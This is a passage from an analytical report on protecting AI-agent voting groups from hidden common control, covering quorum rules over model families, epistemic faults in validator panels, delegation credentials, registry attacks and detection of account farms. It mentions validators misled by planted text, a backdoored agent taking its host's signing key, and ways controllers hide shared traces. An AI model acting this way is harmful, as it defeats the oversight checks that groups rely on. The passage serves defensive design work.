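Suppose 40 of 100 principals use the most popular model family, and the others divide into families of 25, 15, 8, 5, 4 and 3. Twenty principals are outside the three largest families, and 20 > 3 × 6, so the group can lose any one family and six more principals. If it loses the largest family, 46 principals are bad. A plain threshold tolerates at most 33 bad principals, so it could not survive the loss of that family alone.

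A program can apply the rule without a list of all the quorums. The votes are sufficient if, for at least one family, no more than six principals outside it haven't voted. If the family of 40 turns bad, 54 of the other 60 principals can decide without it. That family and six accomplices can't pass anything alone, because whichever family the program sets aside, at least 29 principals outside it haven't voted.

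Existing consensus software can handle rules of this kind. *Consensus Beyond Thresholds* (Alpos and Cachin, 2020) describes quorum rules written as nested formulas, such as "three of these four groups", and built into HotStuff, a Byzantine consensus protocol. It reports no significant slowdown compared with plain counting on up to 40 replicas. One of its examples has only 16 members but 792 quorums, so listing every quorum would quickly become impractical.

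The group doesn't gain tolerance just by growing. Suppose 900 more principals join the hypothetical group and each, perhaps for good reasons, chooses one of the three leading families. The group then has 1,000 members but can still lose only six beyond a single family. If the original 100 had been split among model families as 60, 25, 10, 3 and 2, only five would be outside the three largest, and the group could lose just one principal besides a family.

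### When a misled model can't vote twice

The Q3 condition guards against bad members that vote both ways on the same question. A hostile principal may well do that, but a model with a blind spot usually makes a wrong judgement instead. If the principal's ordinary software holds the signing key and won't sign two votes on one question, the model can support a wrong action but can't help two contradictory decisions pass.

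He and Yu build on this distinction in a July 2026 preprint on what they call Epistemic Byzantine Fault Tolerance. In their system, validators approve or reject proposed actions. A validator may identify itself correctly, answer in time and sign a single vote, yet approve an action that it should have rejected. They call this an epistemic fault. In their example, an operator proposes giving a read-only service account permission to change a production system. Every validator follows the protocol and the quorum approves, but the change breaks the isolation between two parts of the system. He and Yu call this the Honest Quorum Problem, where "honest" means only that the validators followed the protocol.

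A proof shows that no rule based only on identities, signatures and votes can guarantee that an approved action is correct, because the same votes could arrive whether the action is valid or not. A guarantee requires something more, such as a trusted checker or a limit on how many validators will approve the same invalid action. Epistemic Byzantine Fault Tolerance uses such a limit.

There are N validators, up to f of them are Byzantine, and an action needs q votes. He and Yu add two budgets for the validators that follow the protocol:

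- e is the largest number of them that will approve the same invalid action.
- u is the largest number of them whose support for a valid action will be unusable, because they reject it, abstain, answer too late or describe it in a form that doesn't match the others.

These are statistical limits. The designers choose a small probability for each, such as 5%, and set the budget so that the true number exceeds it no more often than that. The group then has to meet three conditions:

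| Requirement | Condition |
|---|---|
| No invalid action passes | q > f + e |
| No two contradictory decisions pass | 2q − N > f |
| A valid action can pass | q ≤ N − f − u |

In the worst case, f Byzantine validators and e misled ones approve an invalid action, so a quorum has to be larger than f + e. The condition on contradictory decisions is the familiar one about overlapping quorums. It doesn't contain e or u, because misled validators sign only once. For a valid action to pass, the group must manage without f silent validators and the u whose support it can't use. With whole numbers, a suitable q exists exactly when

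N > 2f + e + u and N > 3f + 2u

With e and u at zero, the second inequality is N > 3f again.

He and Yu illustrate the conditions with invented figures for seven validators, one of which may be Byzantine. For seven copies of one model, they assume e = 5 and u = 2, so the quorum would have to be larger than six but no larger than four, which is impossible. For seven validators from three families, they assume e = 2 and u = 1, and a quorum of five meets every condition. If the group instead treated misled validators as fully Byzantine, it would need 3 × (1 + 2) + 1 = 10 validators.

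The result for three families depends on the assumption that u = 1. With seven validators from three families, at least three must come from the same family. If those three and the Byzantine validator approve an invalid action, their four votes are too few to pass it. But if the three reject a valid action and the Byzantine validator stays silent, the other three votes are also too few, so the group cannot proceed.

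Their idea can also relax the rule for principals that each run one model. Suppose again that the group lists families as fail-prone, but that every principal's software signs only once, except for the *a* hostile principals. Two quorums leave out at most two families and 2*a* other principals, and only *a* of the principals they share can vote both ways. The group therefore avoids contradictory decisions if more than 3*a* principals are outside the two largest families. This condition also prevents a misled family and *a* hostile principals from forming a quorum by themselves.

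Three families can now be enough. For example, twelve principals in three families of four can survive the loss of one family plus one hostile principal. The table applies both rules to hypothetical groups of 100 principals.

| Principals per family | Hostile principals tolerated besides a bad family, if its members can vote both ways | The same, if its members sign only once |
|---|---|---|
| 25, 25, 25, 25 | 8 | 16 |
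| 40, 25, 15, 8, 5, 4, 3 | 6 | 11 |
| 60, 25, 10, 3, 2 | 1 | 4 |
| 50, 30, 20 | Can't survive a bad family | 6 |

With a single threshold q for everyone, a group split into families of 60, 25, 10, 3 and 2 could not tolerate the loss of its largest family, because He and Yu's condition would require more than 120 members. The list of families solves this by making some votes count for more than others. When the largest family has 60 members, 36 votes from outside it are enough, but its own 60 votes plus four from other families are not. Principals who chose the popular model in good faith may find this unequal treatment hard to accept.

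All this depends on keeping the signing key away from the model. An agent that can read files or run commands on its host may be able to find the key and sign anything with it, and a backdoor could make it do so. A group that doubts its members' software should therefore use the stricter rule about the three largest families.

### What would it take to know the budgets?

He and Yu don't report any measurements of e or u. They describe a study that would compare copies of one model with mixed committees, changing the model, prompt, provider, evidence source or tools one at a time. The only numbers for the two budgets are the invented ones above.

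Estimating small risks takes a lot of testing. If a committee is tested on 500 invalid actions and never fails, that supports a failure rate below about 0.6% at 95% confidence. He and Yu note that a few hundred examples can't justify a claim of one failure in a million. Supporting that claim would take about three million tests without a failure. They suggest that estimates should typically expire after 30 days, so the committee might have to repeat these tests every month. When an estimate expires, they would have the committee raise its threshold to N − f or refer decisions to humans until it has a new estimate.

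The proposed calculation also does not satisfy the definition of e. By definition, e must hold for the worst invalid action in the whole range of tasks, with at most a 5% chance of being wrong. The calculation only limits how often individual tasks exceed the budget, so an estimate at the 5% level could be accepted even if one invalid action in 25 misleads more validators than e allows. An attacker would look for those actions, so an e estimated this way is no safer as a security bound than an average correlation.

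### A working panel of mixed models

*Semantic Quorum Assurance*, an earlier preprint by He and Yu (2026), does report measurements. They built a system that checks changes to cloud infrastructure before they take effect. An agent proposes a change, such as deleting old backups, and submits the evidence behind it. The system picks two, four or seven validators depending on the risk. The validators use different models and take different roles, such as security auditor or database administrator.

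Several rules together replace the simple threshold. No two validators on a panel may have errors that are too closely correlated, and this limit gets stricter as the risk rises. Approvals from validators with good records count for more. Some roles can veto a dangerous change. A separate program, the only one that can make changes, recalculates which validators the system should have picked, so a dishonest coordinator can't assemble a more favorable panel.

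He and Yu tested the prototype on 500 scenarios generated from templates. They used 100 to calibrate the system and held back 400, of which 120 were unsafe, 250 safe and 30 ambiguous. The main results leave out the ambiguous scenarios. They ran each of the others five times.

| Method | Unsafe changes approved | Safe changes rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed policy rules | 34.7% | 2.1% |
| One agent reviewing its own proposal | 18.5% | 8.7% |
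| Panel with one model | 21.0% | 6.8% |
| Full mixed panel | 0.3% | 3.1% |
| Mixed panel without vetoes | 3.7% | 2.6% |
| Mixed models, all with the same general role | 14.8% | 15.1% |

The single-model panel did no better at stopping unsafe changes than a single agent, which fits the evidence that copies make the same mistakes. But some of the mixed panel's improvement may come from stronger models rather than from the mixture, because it included two frontier models while the single-model panel ran a small, fast one. Specialised roles also mattered a great deal. When the validators kept their different models but lost these roles, the panel approved 14.8% of unsafe changes.

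The 0.3% figure represents two approvals in 600 trials, drawn from only 120 scenarios. He and Yu's 95% confidence interval runs up to 0.8%. Their scenarios contained ordinary hazards, such as a backup that looked old but was the only copy. Their list of threats includes text planted to mislead the validators, but none of their four research questions concerns such attacks.

They also simulated what would happen if the validators' errors became more closely correlated. The full panel approved 0.8% of unsafe changes at a correlation of 0.5, 2.6% at 0.75, and 8.4% at complete correlation. These figures come from resampling earlier results under an assumed statistical pattern, so they don't show what a real shared failure would do. In the later preprint, He and Yu also weaken the case for the limit on correlation between pairs of validators by pointing out that two committees can have the same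 error rates and pairwise correlations, yet differ greatly in how often many members approve the same invalid action.

The prototype doesn't address shared ownership, since one organisation chooses, hosts and weights all its validators. The epistemic model allows for hostile members, but f is a count of identities, so the group would still have to count each principal once.

Both preprints are by He and Yu of OpenKedge, and the prototype runs within the company's own framework. The two also designed the scenarios and checked the labels. They say they plan to release the scenarios, prompts and code, which would let others test the panel on cases its designers did not write.

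## How can an instance be tied to its principal by credentials?

A bound on principals helps only if the members of a group can tell which principal controls each instance, a task known as attribution. The usual tool is a credential, a signed statement that anyone with the signer's public key can check. Credentials work well when principals want others to know which agents are theirs, but less well when principals want to hide it.

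### One request, three signatures

Suppose Alice's firm belongs to a buying group of ten firms that vote on suppliers. She asks her agent to look into a supplier, cast the firm's vote by Friday, and spend at most $200 on research. The agent starts a subagent to buy a credit report from a bureau that has never dealt with the firm.

*AIP* (2026), a research proposal for an agent identity protocol, includes a token format for such cases. For a single agent calling a single tool, it uses a short signed statement. When agents delegate to other agents, it uses a chained token based on an existing format called Biscuit. Each party adds a signed block, and later blocks can only tighten the restrictions in earlier ones. In simplified form, the chain for Alice's request looks like this:

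| Who signs | What the signature covers |
|---|---|
| Alice, with the firm's key | The agent's public key; permission to buy reports for up to $200 and to cast the firm's vote; expiry on Friday |
| The agent, with its own key | The subagent's public key; permission to buy reports for up to $50; expiry in one hour |
| The subagent, with its own key | The request for one credit report at $30 |

The bureau needs the firm's public key from a source it trusts. It then checks that this key signed the first block, that the key named in the first block signed the second, and that the key named in the second signed the request. It also checks the request against the restrictions in both blocks. It can do this without contacting Alice. The second block would rule out a request by the subagent to vote, and appending another block that allowed voting wouldn't help, because the earlier restriction would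 still apply.

The subagent's signature covers the contents of the request, so nobody can reuse it for a different purchase. According to *Provable Authority* (2026), Google's Agent Payments Protocol similarly records the user's consent as a signed mandate bound to the contents of the transaction.

The bound on principals requires the other members of a voting group to be able to tell instances apart and to tell whose instances they are. This chain lets them do both, because every instance has its own key and every chain starts with the firm's signature.

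Narrowing limits what each holder may do, but not how many holders there are. Alice's agent could authorize ten subagents to spend $50 each, and all ten would have valid chains that together let them spend $500. It could also let all ten vote. Somebody therefore has to keep a running total. *Provable Authority* proposes a protocol that reserves part of an overall limit before issuing a single-use credential. A voting group can similarly keep one ballot for each firm whose key starts a chain and refuse a second vote.

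Most deployed systems use OAuth instead, a standard that lets a user give an application access to an account without sharing the password. When an agent acts for a user, it can present its own credential and the user's token to an authorization server. The server then issues a new token that names the user and the agent separately, as Otsuka and colleagues describe. If the agent delegates to another agent, the server can nest the names of successive agents inside the token.

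*AIP* overlooks these nested names when it claims that OAuth tokens contain no delegation chain. Its complaint about narrowing permissions is better founded, because, as *Bounded Agents* (2026) points out, recording a chain doesn't reduce the permissions at each step. According to *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026), the permissions depend on what the client requests, so a client can receive more than an intermediary in the chain had. For example, Alice's subagent could request a token that allows voting, and the server might grant it because Alice herself may vote.

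Two firms may also share an agent. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes VERA, a scheme in which a shared agent keeps its access after one firm withdraws its delegation, as long as another independent authorization remains. That is sensible for file access, but in voting a shared agent would belong to both firms, so the group should either bar it from voting or assume that it turns bad if either firm does.

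### Finished standards and drafts

OAuth 2.0 has been a standard since 2012, and OpenID Connect, a login standard from the OpenID Foundation, builds on it. The Model Context Protocol, which connects agents to tools, requires the newer OAuth 2.1. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) notes that OAuth 2.1 handles delegation the same way 2.0 does, and that OAuth's designers never meant it for agents that delegate to other agents.

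The work on longer chains is still in draft. *Credential Delegation for AI Agents* (2026) is one of several dozen individual drafts on agent identity or delegation that it reports the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the Internet's technical standards, had by July 2026. It also reports that no standard defines a portable record of which agent used whose credential, for what, and through which chain. In June the IETF group responsible for OAuth revised its charter to include agents that act for users.

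*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) seems to be the draft that has advanced furthest. Its writers work for companies including Amazon Web Services, Okta and OpenAI. It explains how to apply OAuth and an existing architecture for identifying software, and defines no new protocol. An IETF working group adopted the draft, and by 9 September the group's own version had replaced the original. Adoption commits the group to working on the text but does not make it a standard. The July version was meant to be "Informational", a category for documents that don't set standards.

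Other drafts address passing authority from one company to another, which matters most for a group of separate principals. Reece (2026), in *Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity*, argues that current tokens suit short delegation chains within a single organisation, but cannot adequately express, limit or verify authority that agents pass on repeatedly. Liu and Xue (2026), in *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework*, try to combine several OAuth extensions, including one for chains of agents.

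The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is at an earlier stage. Its February concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), asks whether agent identities should be tied to hardware, software or organisational boundaries, and how anyone would enforce this. Identiverse's conference announcement, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, reports more than 600 formal responses and a planned demonstration project. NIST's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* page still lists the project as soliciting comments.

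Current standards already let a company's agent prove whom it acts for, but a subagent two or three delegations away at a different company needs a scheme that both companies have agreed on privately.

### What registries bind an agent to

The credit bureau in the example needed the firm's public key, which a registry can supply along with a record of who owns each agent. But the listed owner may be a verified person, a blockchain account or just another key.

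*Attacks and Mitigations for Distributed Governance of Agentic AI under Byzantine Adversaries* (Laws, Oprea and Nita-Rotaru, 2026) describes SAGA, a research system in which users register their agents with a central service called the Provider. A user proves their identity through a service such as OpenID Connect, and the Provider allows one account per human. The user then registers each agent with an identifier cryptographically bound to the user, a supply of one-time keys, and a contact policy that specifies which agents may reach it and how often. When agent B wants to contact agent A, the Provider checks A's policy and gives B one of A's one-time keys. The two agents use the key to set up a token that expires after a certain time or number of requests.

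ERC-8004 is a proposed standard for Ethereum, a blockchain that can run programs. It defines registries for agents' identities, reputations and validation results. Each entry belongs to a blockchain account, and anyone can open as many accounts as they like. Xia and colleagues list ERC-8004 as still a draft and rate its verifiability as low because it relies on attestations made outside the blockchain. They note that it doesn't work together with ERC-8126, another proposed standard for registering agents. If both came into use, adding up their lists could count the same agent twice.

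*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (October 2026) proposes a decentralized identity system with no central registrar. Each agent generates its own identifier from its public key. A credential signed by the owner names the person responsible, and a second credential grants specific powers for a limited time, such as trading up to $50,000 for 30 days. The system also records a fingerprint of the model, which raises the separate problem of proving which weights an agent actually runs.

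One of the proposal's theorems, titled "Sybil and Impersonation Resistance", covers only impersonation. It shows that nobody can pass as a registered agent without that agent's private key. According to a remark after the proof, registration fees are meant to limit the mass creation of valid identities. An owner's identifier is also just a key, so one person can generate ten and appear as ten owners. If an agent with a pseudonymous owner causes damage, the system can prove which identifier is liable but can't make anyone pay.

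| System | What stands behind an agent | Limit on agents per principal | Can others see which agents share a principal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAGA | A person whose identity an outside service has checked | None described | Yes, if agents can see the user behind each identifier |
| ERC-8004 | A blockchain account | None | Only if the principal uses one account |
| *Who is the 'I' in AI?* | An owner's self-generated identifier | None, but each registration costs a fee | Only if the agents disclose their owner, who uses one identifier |

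For a voting group, the last column matters more than the missing limits, and SAGA does best in that column because it ties its accounts to people. But the group then depends on the Provider to check those people honestly.

### When the registry cheats

SAGA's original design assumes a trustworthy Provider. Laws and colleagues asked what happens if an attacker, perhaps an insider at the cloud company that hosts it, controls part of it. They assumed that several machines run the Provider using Raft, a protocol that tolerates crashes but not lies, and that the attacker controls a minority of the machines, including the leader. They then carried out 16 attacks, which fall into six groups:

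- keeping legitimate users or agents out
- admitting users without checking who they are
- leaking private data
- blocking changes to an agent, including its removal
- letting agents make forbidden contacts
- blocking permitted ones

The Provider does the most damage to a count of principals when it admits users without checking their identity. An accomplice admitted this way can open any number of accounts, each of which looks like a different verified human. A corrupted entry can also occupy a real person's only account. Because the system allows no duplicates, that person may stay locked out even after someone repairs the Provider.

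Laws and colleagues tested several repairs. The strongest makes the Provider itself Byzantine fault tolerant, using four replicas instead of three to survive one bad machine.

| Repair | How it works | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Byzantine replication | Replicas must agree on every change | About 1% of the original throughput |
| Monitoring | The cloud operator compares the Provider's traffic with its database | About 95% of the original throughput |
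| Auditing | Users send test requests whose correct answers they know | About 85% of the original throughput |
| Hybrid | Only the most sensitive users and agents get Byzantine replication | As little as twice the original delay |

The delay from Byzantine replication looks less serious for a single user. Setting up contact between agents on different continents added about 2.5 seconds, compared with 0.3 seconds in the original system, while the models' own processing took between 8 and 34 seconds in the three test tasks. The low throughput would matter for a registry with many users. Laws and colleagues replicated only the database in these benchmarks, so a complete system would be somewhat slower.

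Byzantine replication can't prevent leaks, because one bad replica can copy whatever it stores. If one cloud company hosts all four replicas, an insider there may control them all, so the replicas, like the members of the voting group, need separate principals.

Auditing seems weakest against the attack that matters most for counting. Suppose that the Provider misbehaves on a share α of requests and that each check detects misbehaviour with probability q. Then m checks catch it with probability

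1 − (1 − αq)^m

With four checks, perfect detection and α = 0.3, this is about 76% per round of auditing. But the formula assumes that the Provider can't tell auditors from other users. A Provider can admit its own accomplices without identifying auditors, by agreeing on a username with each accomplice beforehand and rejecting everyone else who fails the identity check, including auditors. The researchers' detection test also left out attacks on identity verification, so it doesn't show how well auditing or monitoring would catch them. A monitor could probably catch them if it received the identity service's answers directly and compared them with the list of accounts.

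### One person, one credential

SAGA's rule of one account per human depends on someone establishing that two applicants are different people. Proof-of-personhood systems are designed for this. Some compare an applicant's biometric data with that of everyone already enrolled, and others analyse who vouches for whom in a social network. Once each person has exactly one credential, a service can set a quota per person, such as one vote or five agents.

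Xia and colleagues object that these proofs don't carry over to AI agents. An agent has no body, and an operator can duplicate its abilities at almost no cost, so two agents with valid identifiers may be copies run by the same operator. They list the problem as open and suggest that an agent's uniqueness might rest on a fingerprint of its model, a statement by its operator, or money put at risk.

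One reply is that only the human owner has to be unique. If every agent's chain of credentials starts with a person, and each person has one credential, the group can count people and ignore how many copies each one runs. This answers the objection for voting bounds.

The reply doesn't cover everything Xia and colleagues want, however. One of their aims is to cap the total voting power of AI agents in a blockchain's governance, so that decisions still reflect what human stakeholders want. Enforcing the cap requires knowing both that a vote belongs to a unique person and whether that person or the agent decided how to cast it.

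Biometric scans also cannot identify companies, and many principals are companies. Counting registered companies or their employees instead brings back the earlier problem that one owner can increase either number.

### Quotas without names

A credential that names its holder creates privacy risks. Under the October proposal, if an owner always uses the same identifier, anyone who sees it can link all of that owner's agents across every market where they trade. SAGA's Provider stores email addresses and login credentials, and Laws and colleagues warn that the damage from leaking them would remain after any repair.

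A group can enforce a quota without learning who its members are, using methods that cryptographers have studied for about two decades. In outline, Alice proves once to an issuer that she is a real person who hasn't enrolled before. Her device picks a secret number s, and the issuer signs it without seeing it. Now suppose she wants to enter agents in a group named c, which allows k agents per person. For her agent number j, she computes a tag:

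t = F(s, c, j), with j from 1 to k

F is a function whose output looks random to anyone who doesn't know s. Alice sends the tag with a zero-knowledge proof that an issuer signed some s, that t was computed from this s, and that j lies between 1 and k. The proof convinces a checker of these facts without revealing anything else. It also covers the agent's public key, so nobody can transfer the proof to a different agent.

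The group accepts the agent if the proof is valid and the tag is new. If Alice tries to enter more agents than the limit allows, she has to reuse a value of j, which produces a tag already on the list. Her tags are different in another group because c is different, so the two groups can't find out that they share a member.

A quota above one reduces the number of dishonest people the group can tolerate, because the group can't tell which tags belong to the same person and has to treat them as separate members. Suppose 100 people may each enter up to five agents, and honest people enter one while dishonest people enter five. With nine dishonest people, there are 91 + 45 = 136 members, and the fault bound holds because 136 > 3 × 45. With ten, there are 90 + 50 = 140 members, and it fails because 140 < 3 × 50. With a quota of one, the group could tolerate 33 dishonest people, since 100 > 3 ×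 33.

The group can recover the full 33 by leaving j out of the formula, so that each person has one tag per group, shared by all of that person's agents. Other members then learn that thirty agents have the same owner, but not who the owner is. This seems better for voting, since it groups the instances correctly without naming the owner.

Anonymity also makes it harder to catch a dishonest issuer. Laws and colleagues suggest that after an attack on SAGA's identity checks, investigators could compare the list of users with the identity service's records. If tags can't be linked to people, investigators have no list to compare, and an issuer can invent a thousand people whose tags look like anyone else's. Accepting several issuers doesn't help, because one person can then enrol with each of them and get several tags.

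Anonymous tags also make it harder to assign liability. Arbel and colleagues want each harmful act traced to a human, which such tags prevent. The group could require every applicant to include their name in encrypted form, readable only by a court or another trusted party. This would restore accountability, but that party could then identify everyone.

### Credentials in other hands

Everything so far assumes that the person to whom a credential was issued, whether or not it reveals their name, is the one who directs the agent. This assumption fails when someone steals the credential, rents it, or secretly directs the agent through the credential's holder, even if the cryptography works as intended.

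Theft is the easiest of these to contain. An intruder who has the key of Alice's firm can vote as the firm, but the firm then counts as one bad principal, which the bound allows for. Short expiry times limit how long a stolen token works, and owners can withdraw a credential if they notice in time. In the example from *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, trades above $10,000 take effect after 64 blockchain blocks, about 13 minutes. A withdrawal takes about 20 blocks to become final, so the owner has about 44 blocks, or roughly nine minutes, to notice the theft and withdraw the credential. The paper's proof treats a withdrawal at any point in the waiting period as soon enough, which is wrong for the last 20 blocks. A voting group could set a similar delay between counting the votes and acting on them.

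Renting is harder to prevent because the holder cooperates. Suppose a company pays forty people to lend it their personhood credentials. Each can sign an ordinary delegation to one of the company's agents without handing over any secrets. The signatures are genuine, all forty people exist, and each has used only their own quota. A secret ballot makes buying votes risky because the buyer can't check how the seller voted, but a company that rents credentials doesn't need to check, because its own agents cast the votes.

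Issuers can discourage lending by having the same secret control other valuable things, such as a bank account, so that lending it gives access to those too. Delegation defeats this, because the holder can grant only the right to vote in one group. The group could refuse delegated votes and require each person to approve every vote in person, but then the agents would no longer be voting on their own. Anonymous tags also make renting harder to spot, because the same forty people could turn up in one group after another without anyone being able to connect their tags.

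A nominee is someone who registers an agent or a company in their own name but takes instructions from someone else. A public register of owners, such as the one proposed for A-corps, would list the nominee. Being listed might deter some people from acting as nominees, since they would be legally responsible for what the agents did. But a nominee with no money has little to lose, and a subsidiary's director may see following the parent company's orders as a normal part of the job.

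A chain of signatures proves who authorised an agent but not who told that person to sign, so a principal that rents identities or uses nominees passes every check described here. Other members would have to look for evidence of common control in the agents' behaviour.

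## Can common control be detected when the principal hides it?

A principal that rents credentials or works through nominees still has to run its agents somewhere, pay for them and tell them what to do. This can leave traces that several of its instances share, such as a payment card, a network address or a pattern of acting at the same moment. Investigators can group accounts by these traces when an owner won't cooperate.

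Attempts to detect common control can go wrong in two ways. A splitting error attributes one principal's instances to several principals, which gives that principal extra votes. A merging error attributes several principals' instances to one principal, which takes votes away from members entitled to them. Either error changes the number of principals that a fault bound relies on. Investigators who demand more evidence before linking two accounts will make fewer merging errors and more splitting errors.

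### Relay families in Tor

Tor is a network of volunteer-run servers, called relays, that hides who is visiting which website. It passes each connection through several relays, and someone who runs both the first and the last can match the traffic and identify the visitor. Tor therefore asks anyone who runs more than one relay to declare them as a family, and its software avoids using two relays from the same family for one connection. Two relays form a family only if each lists the other, so nobody can cause a merging error by claiming a stranger's relay.

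Tor had about 400 declared families among its 7,000 relays in February 2016, according to *Identifying and characterizing Sybils in the Tor network* (2016). An attacker has no reason to declare one, so the researchers wrote a program, sybilhunter, that searches archived data for relays that have similar configurations or go online and offline together. In nine years of data, they found undeclared groups that included botnets, academic experiments and relays that hijacked Bitcoin payments. Nobody has a list of the true owners, so we can't know how many groups the search missed. An operator who configured every relay separately and restarted them at different times would have been much harder to find.

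### What it costs to remove a trace

The most useful traces of common control are those that take more money or effort to hide with each additional account. A script that adds random delays can hide the timing of 30,000 accounts as easily as that of two, but a principal that wants a separate payment card for each account has to obtain 30,000 cards.

| Trace | Who can see it | How a careful controller removes it | Cost |
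|---|---|---|---|
| Shared payment method | The provider or platform | Uses a different card or paying company for each account | Rises with every account |
| Shared network address | The provider or platform | Routes traffic through proxies, such as ordinary home connections | Rises with accounts and traffic |
| Burst of registrations | The platform, or everyone if the register is public | Registers slowly, or buys old accounts | Planning ahead, or a price per account |
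| Matching times of activity | Everyone who receives the messages | Adds random delays | One script, and slower replies |
| Similar wording | Everyone who reads the messages | Gives each account different instructions | Very little |
| Shared servers behind the accounts | The platform, sometimes | Hosts each account separately | Rises with every account |
| Voting together | Everyone, if votes are public | Lets the accounts vote differently | The influence that the extra votes were for |

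Apart from voting together, the traces that are hardest to remove are usually hidden from other members. Reid and colleagues distinguish shared environments, where organisations accept a common set of rules, from open ones without a central authority. In a shared environment, the platform's operator may hold payment records and could tell the group which accounts share a card. In an open one, members may have only messages and votes to go on.

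### Anthropic's false accounts

AI companies have payment and network records that a voting group lacks. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Distillation means training one model on another's output. Anthropic doesn't offer commercial access to Claude in China, so the developers allegedly went through resellers.

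| Developer | Exchanges | Evidence that Anthropic cites |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Synchronized traffic, identical patterns and shared payment methods; request metadata that led to particular researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Request metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Request metadata and infrastructure; timing that fitted its public product plans |

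Request metadata is the technical information sent with a request, not its text. For some campaigns, Anthropic also had reports from other companies that saw the same actors on their platforms. It claims high confidence in all three attributions but doesn't publish an error rate or the underlying records. The three developers didn't respond to CNBC's request for comment, according to Adevărul's *Mii de conturi false, folosite pentru accesarea modelelor Anthropic*, a Romanian account of CNBC's story.

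Moonshot used hundreds of accounts of different types and reached Claude by several routes, which made the campaign harder to recognise as one operation. Grouping the accounts only by similarity could easily have split Moonshot into several principals. Anthropic identified Moonshot through metadata that pointed to its staff.

The resellers create the opposite problem. One of them ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation traffic with requests from unrelated customers. Grouping the accounts by infrastructure would correctly identify the reseller as their operator, but it would not show who decides what they send, because it would merge the developer with the reseller's other customers. A voting group whose members rent agents through a common intermediary would face the same ambiguity.

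Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026), Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges from over 3,500 accounts between May and July to Alibaba. Moonshot allegedly used 5,380 accounts, most of which appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. According to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data*, it relayed nearly 300,000 requests from its own customers to Claude in one ten-day period. Real customers send varied requests, so a test for repetitive prompts would probably detect little of this traffic.

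The volume of traffic can still reveal such campaigns. Alibaba's alleged accounts averaged about 43,000 exchanges each. Adevărul lists warning signs such as accounts that send thousands of questions instead of a few dozen, and large numbers of new accounts that appear at once. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told CNBC that stopping the problem completely was very hard but slowing it down was worthwhile. An agent that joins a group only to vote sends a few words per decision, and its owner can register it months in advance. Anthropic's success in finding accounts that had to extract millions of answers is therefore weak evidence that anyone could find accounts that only vote.

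Criminals can already buy or automate much of what the table calls for. Adevărul mentions stolen card details and compromised AI accounts for sale on the dark web. Fingerprint's *6 takeaways from Anthropic's Threat Intelligence Report for fraud and risk teams* (2026) describes a Russian-speaking fraudster who combined home Internet connections, disguised browsers and automated identity checks to open accounts that each looked like a different person on a different device. The fraudster also lured people to a false website that sent them to a genuine identity check, then took over their sessions once they had passed. Fingerprint concludes that a verified identity on an unfamiliar device is suspicious. It has an interest in that conclusion because it sells tools for recognising devices, but the conclusion seems right in this case, since the identity was real and only the device and session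 were wrong.

### 1.5 million agents and 17,000 owners

Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents, opened in late January 2026. Within days the security company Wiz found that a key visible in the site's code let anyone read and change its database. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that the site claimed 1.5 million registered agents, but the database listed only about 17,000 owners, or 88 agents per owner. The site didn't limit how fast anyone could register agents, and Wiz says a simple loop could have added millions. If all the agents had been members of one voting group, a newcomer who added 750,000 more could have violated n > 3f.

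The ratio is an average, so it doesn't show how many owners had one agent and how many had thousands. The owner records Wiz retrieved contained email addresses and handles on the social network X, so a person with several X accounts may appear as several owners. The records also don't show who posted. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook* points out that anyone with an agent's exposed token could act as that agent, and Wiz found that people could post as "agents" with an ordinary web request. Most registered agents may have done nothing, since *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) found only 55,932 different authors in the site's first two weeks.

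Li tried to separate agents that ran by themselves from agents that a person was prompting. Moltbook's agents use a framework called OpenClaw, which wakes each agent at set intervals, typically every four hours or more. Li reasoned that an agent left alone would post regularly and that a person's prompts would make its posting less regular. Li measured this with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between an agent's posts divided by their mean. Of the 9,838 authors with at least five posts, 15.3% had a value below 0.5, which Li classed as autonomous, and 54.8% had a value above 1.0, which Li classed as human-influenced. The method could not classify the 82% of authors who had posted fewer than five times.

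*Form Without Function* (2026) draws the opposite conclusion from the same kind of irregularity. It measures the gaps between all actions, including comments, for 100 of the most active agents on the site. The timing of 99 of them was irregular, with median gaps under four minutes, which the study takes as a strong sign of automation. A program can indeed produce irregular timing. Suppose that every four hours, a program posts five times within a few seconds. Four gaps out of five are tiny and the fifth is nearly four hours, so the coefficient of variation is about 2. Li's thresholds would class this fully automatic agent as human-influenced.

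Li's main evidence for the method is a shutdown of about 44 hours, after which every owner had to log their agents in again. Authors with irregular timing made up 87.7% of those who posted in the first six hours after the restart, and Li infers that people came back first. But Li also reports that the share of regular authors peaked at 47.9% in the days after the restart, and attributes this to automatic agents resuming before people did because they needed no new setup. These two explanations contradict each other. Li acknowledges having no accounts known to be human-driven or autonomous to check the results against.

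Moltbook's own test for whether an account is an AI also had problems. *Autoreflection* (2026) found that an agent called eudaemon_0 posted 6,224 comments in eleven days, and that 48% of the gaps between them were under five seconds. Moltbook briefly suspended the agent for failing the test, then reinstated it.

Even a perfect test of autonomy wouldn't identify an agent's owner. *When Agents Talk* (2026) describes how people who own agents on Moltbook write files that set the agents' beliefs, personality and posting rules. An agent that posts by itself for weeks can still be one of a hundred agents carrying out the same owner's plan.

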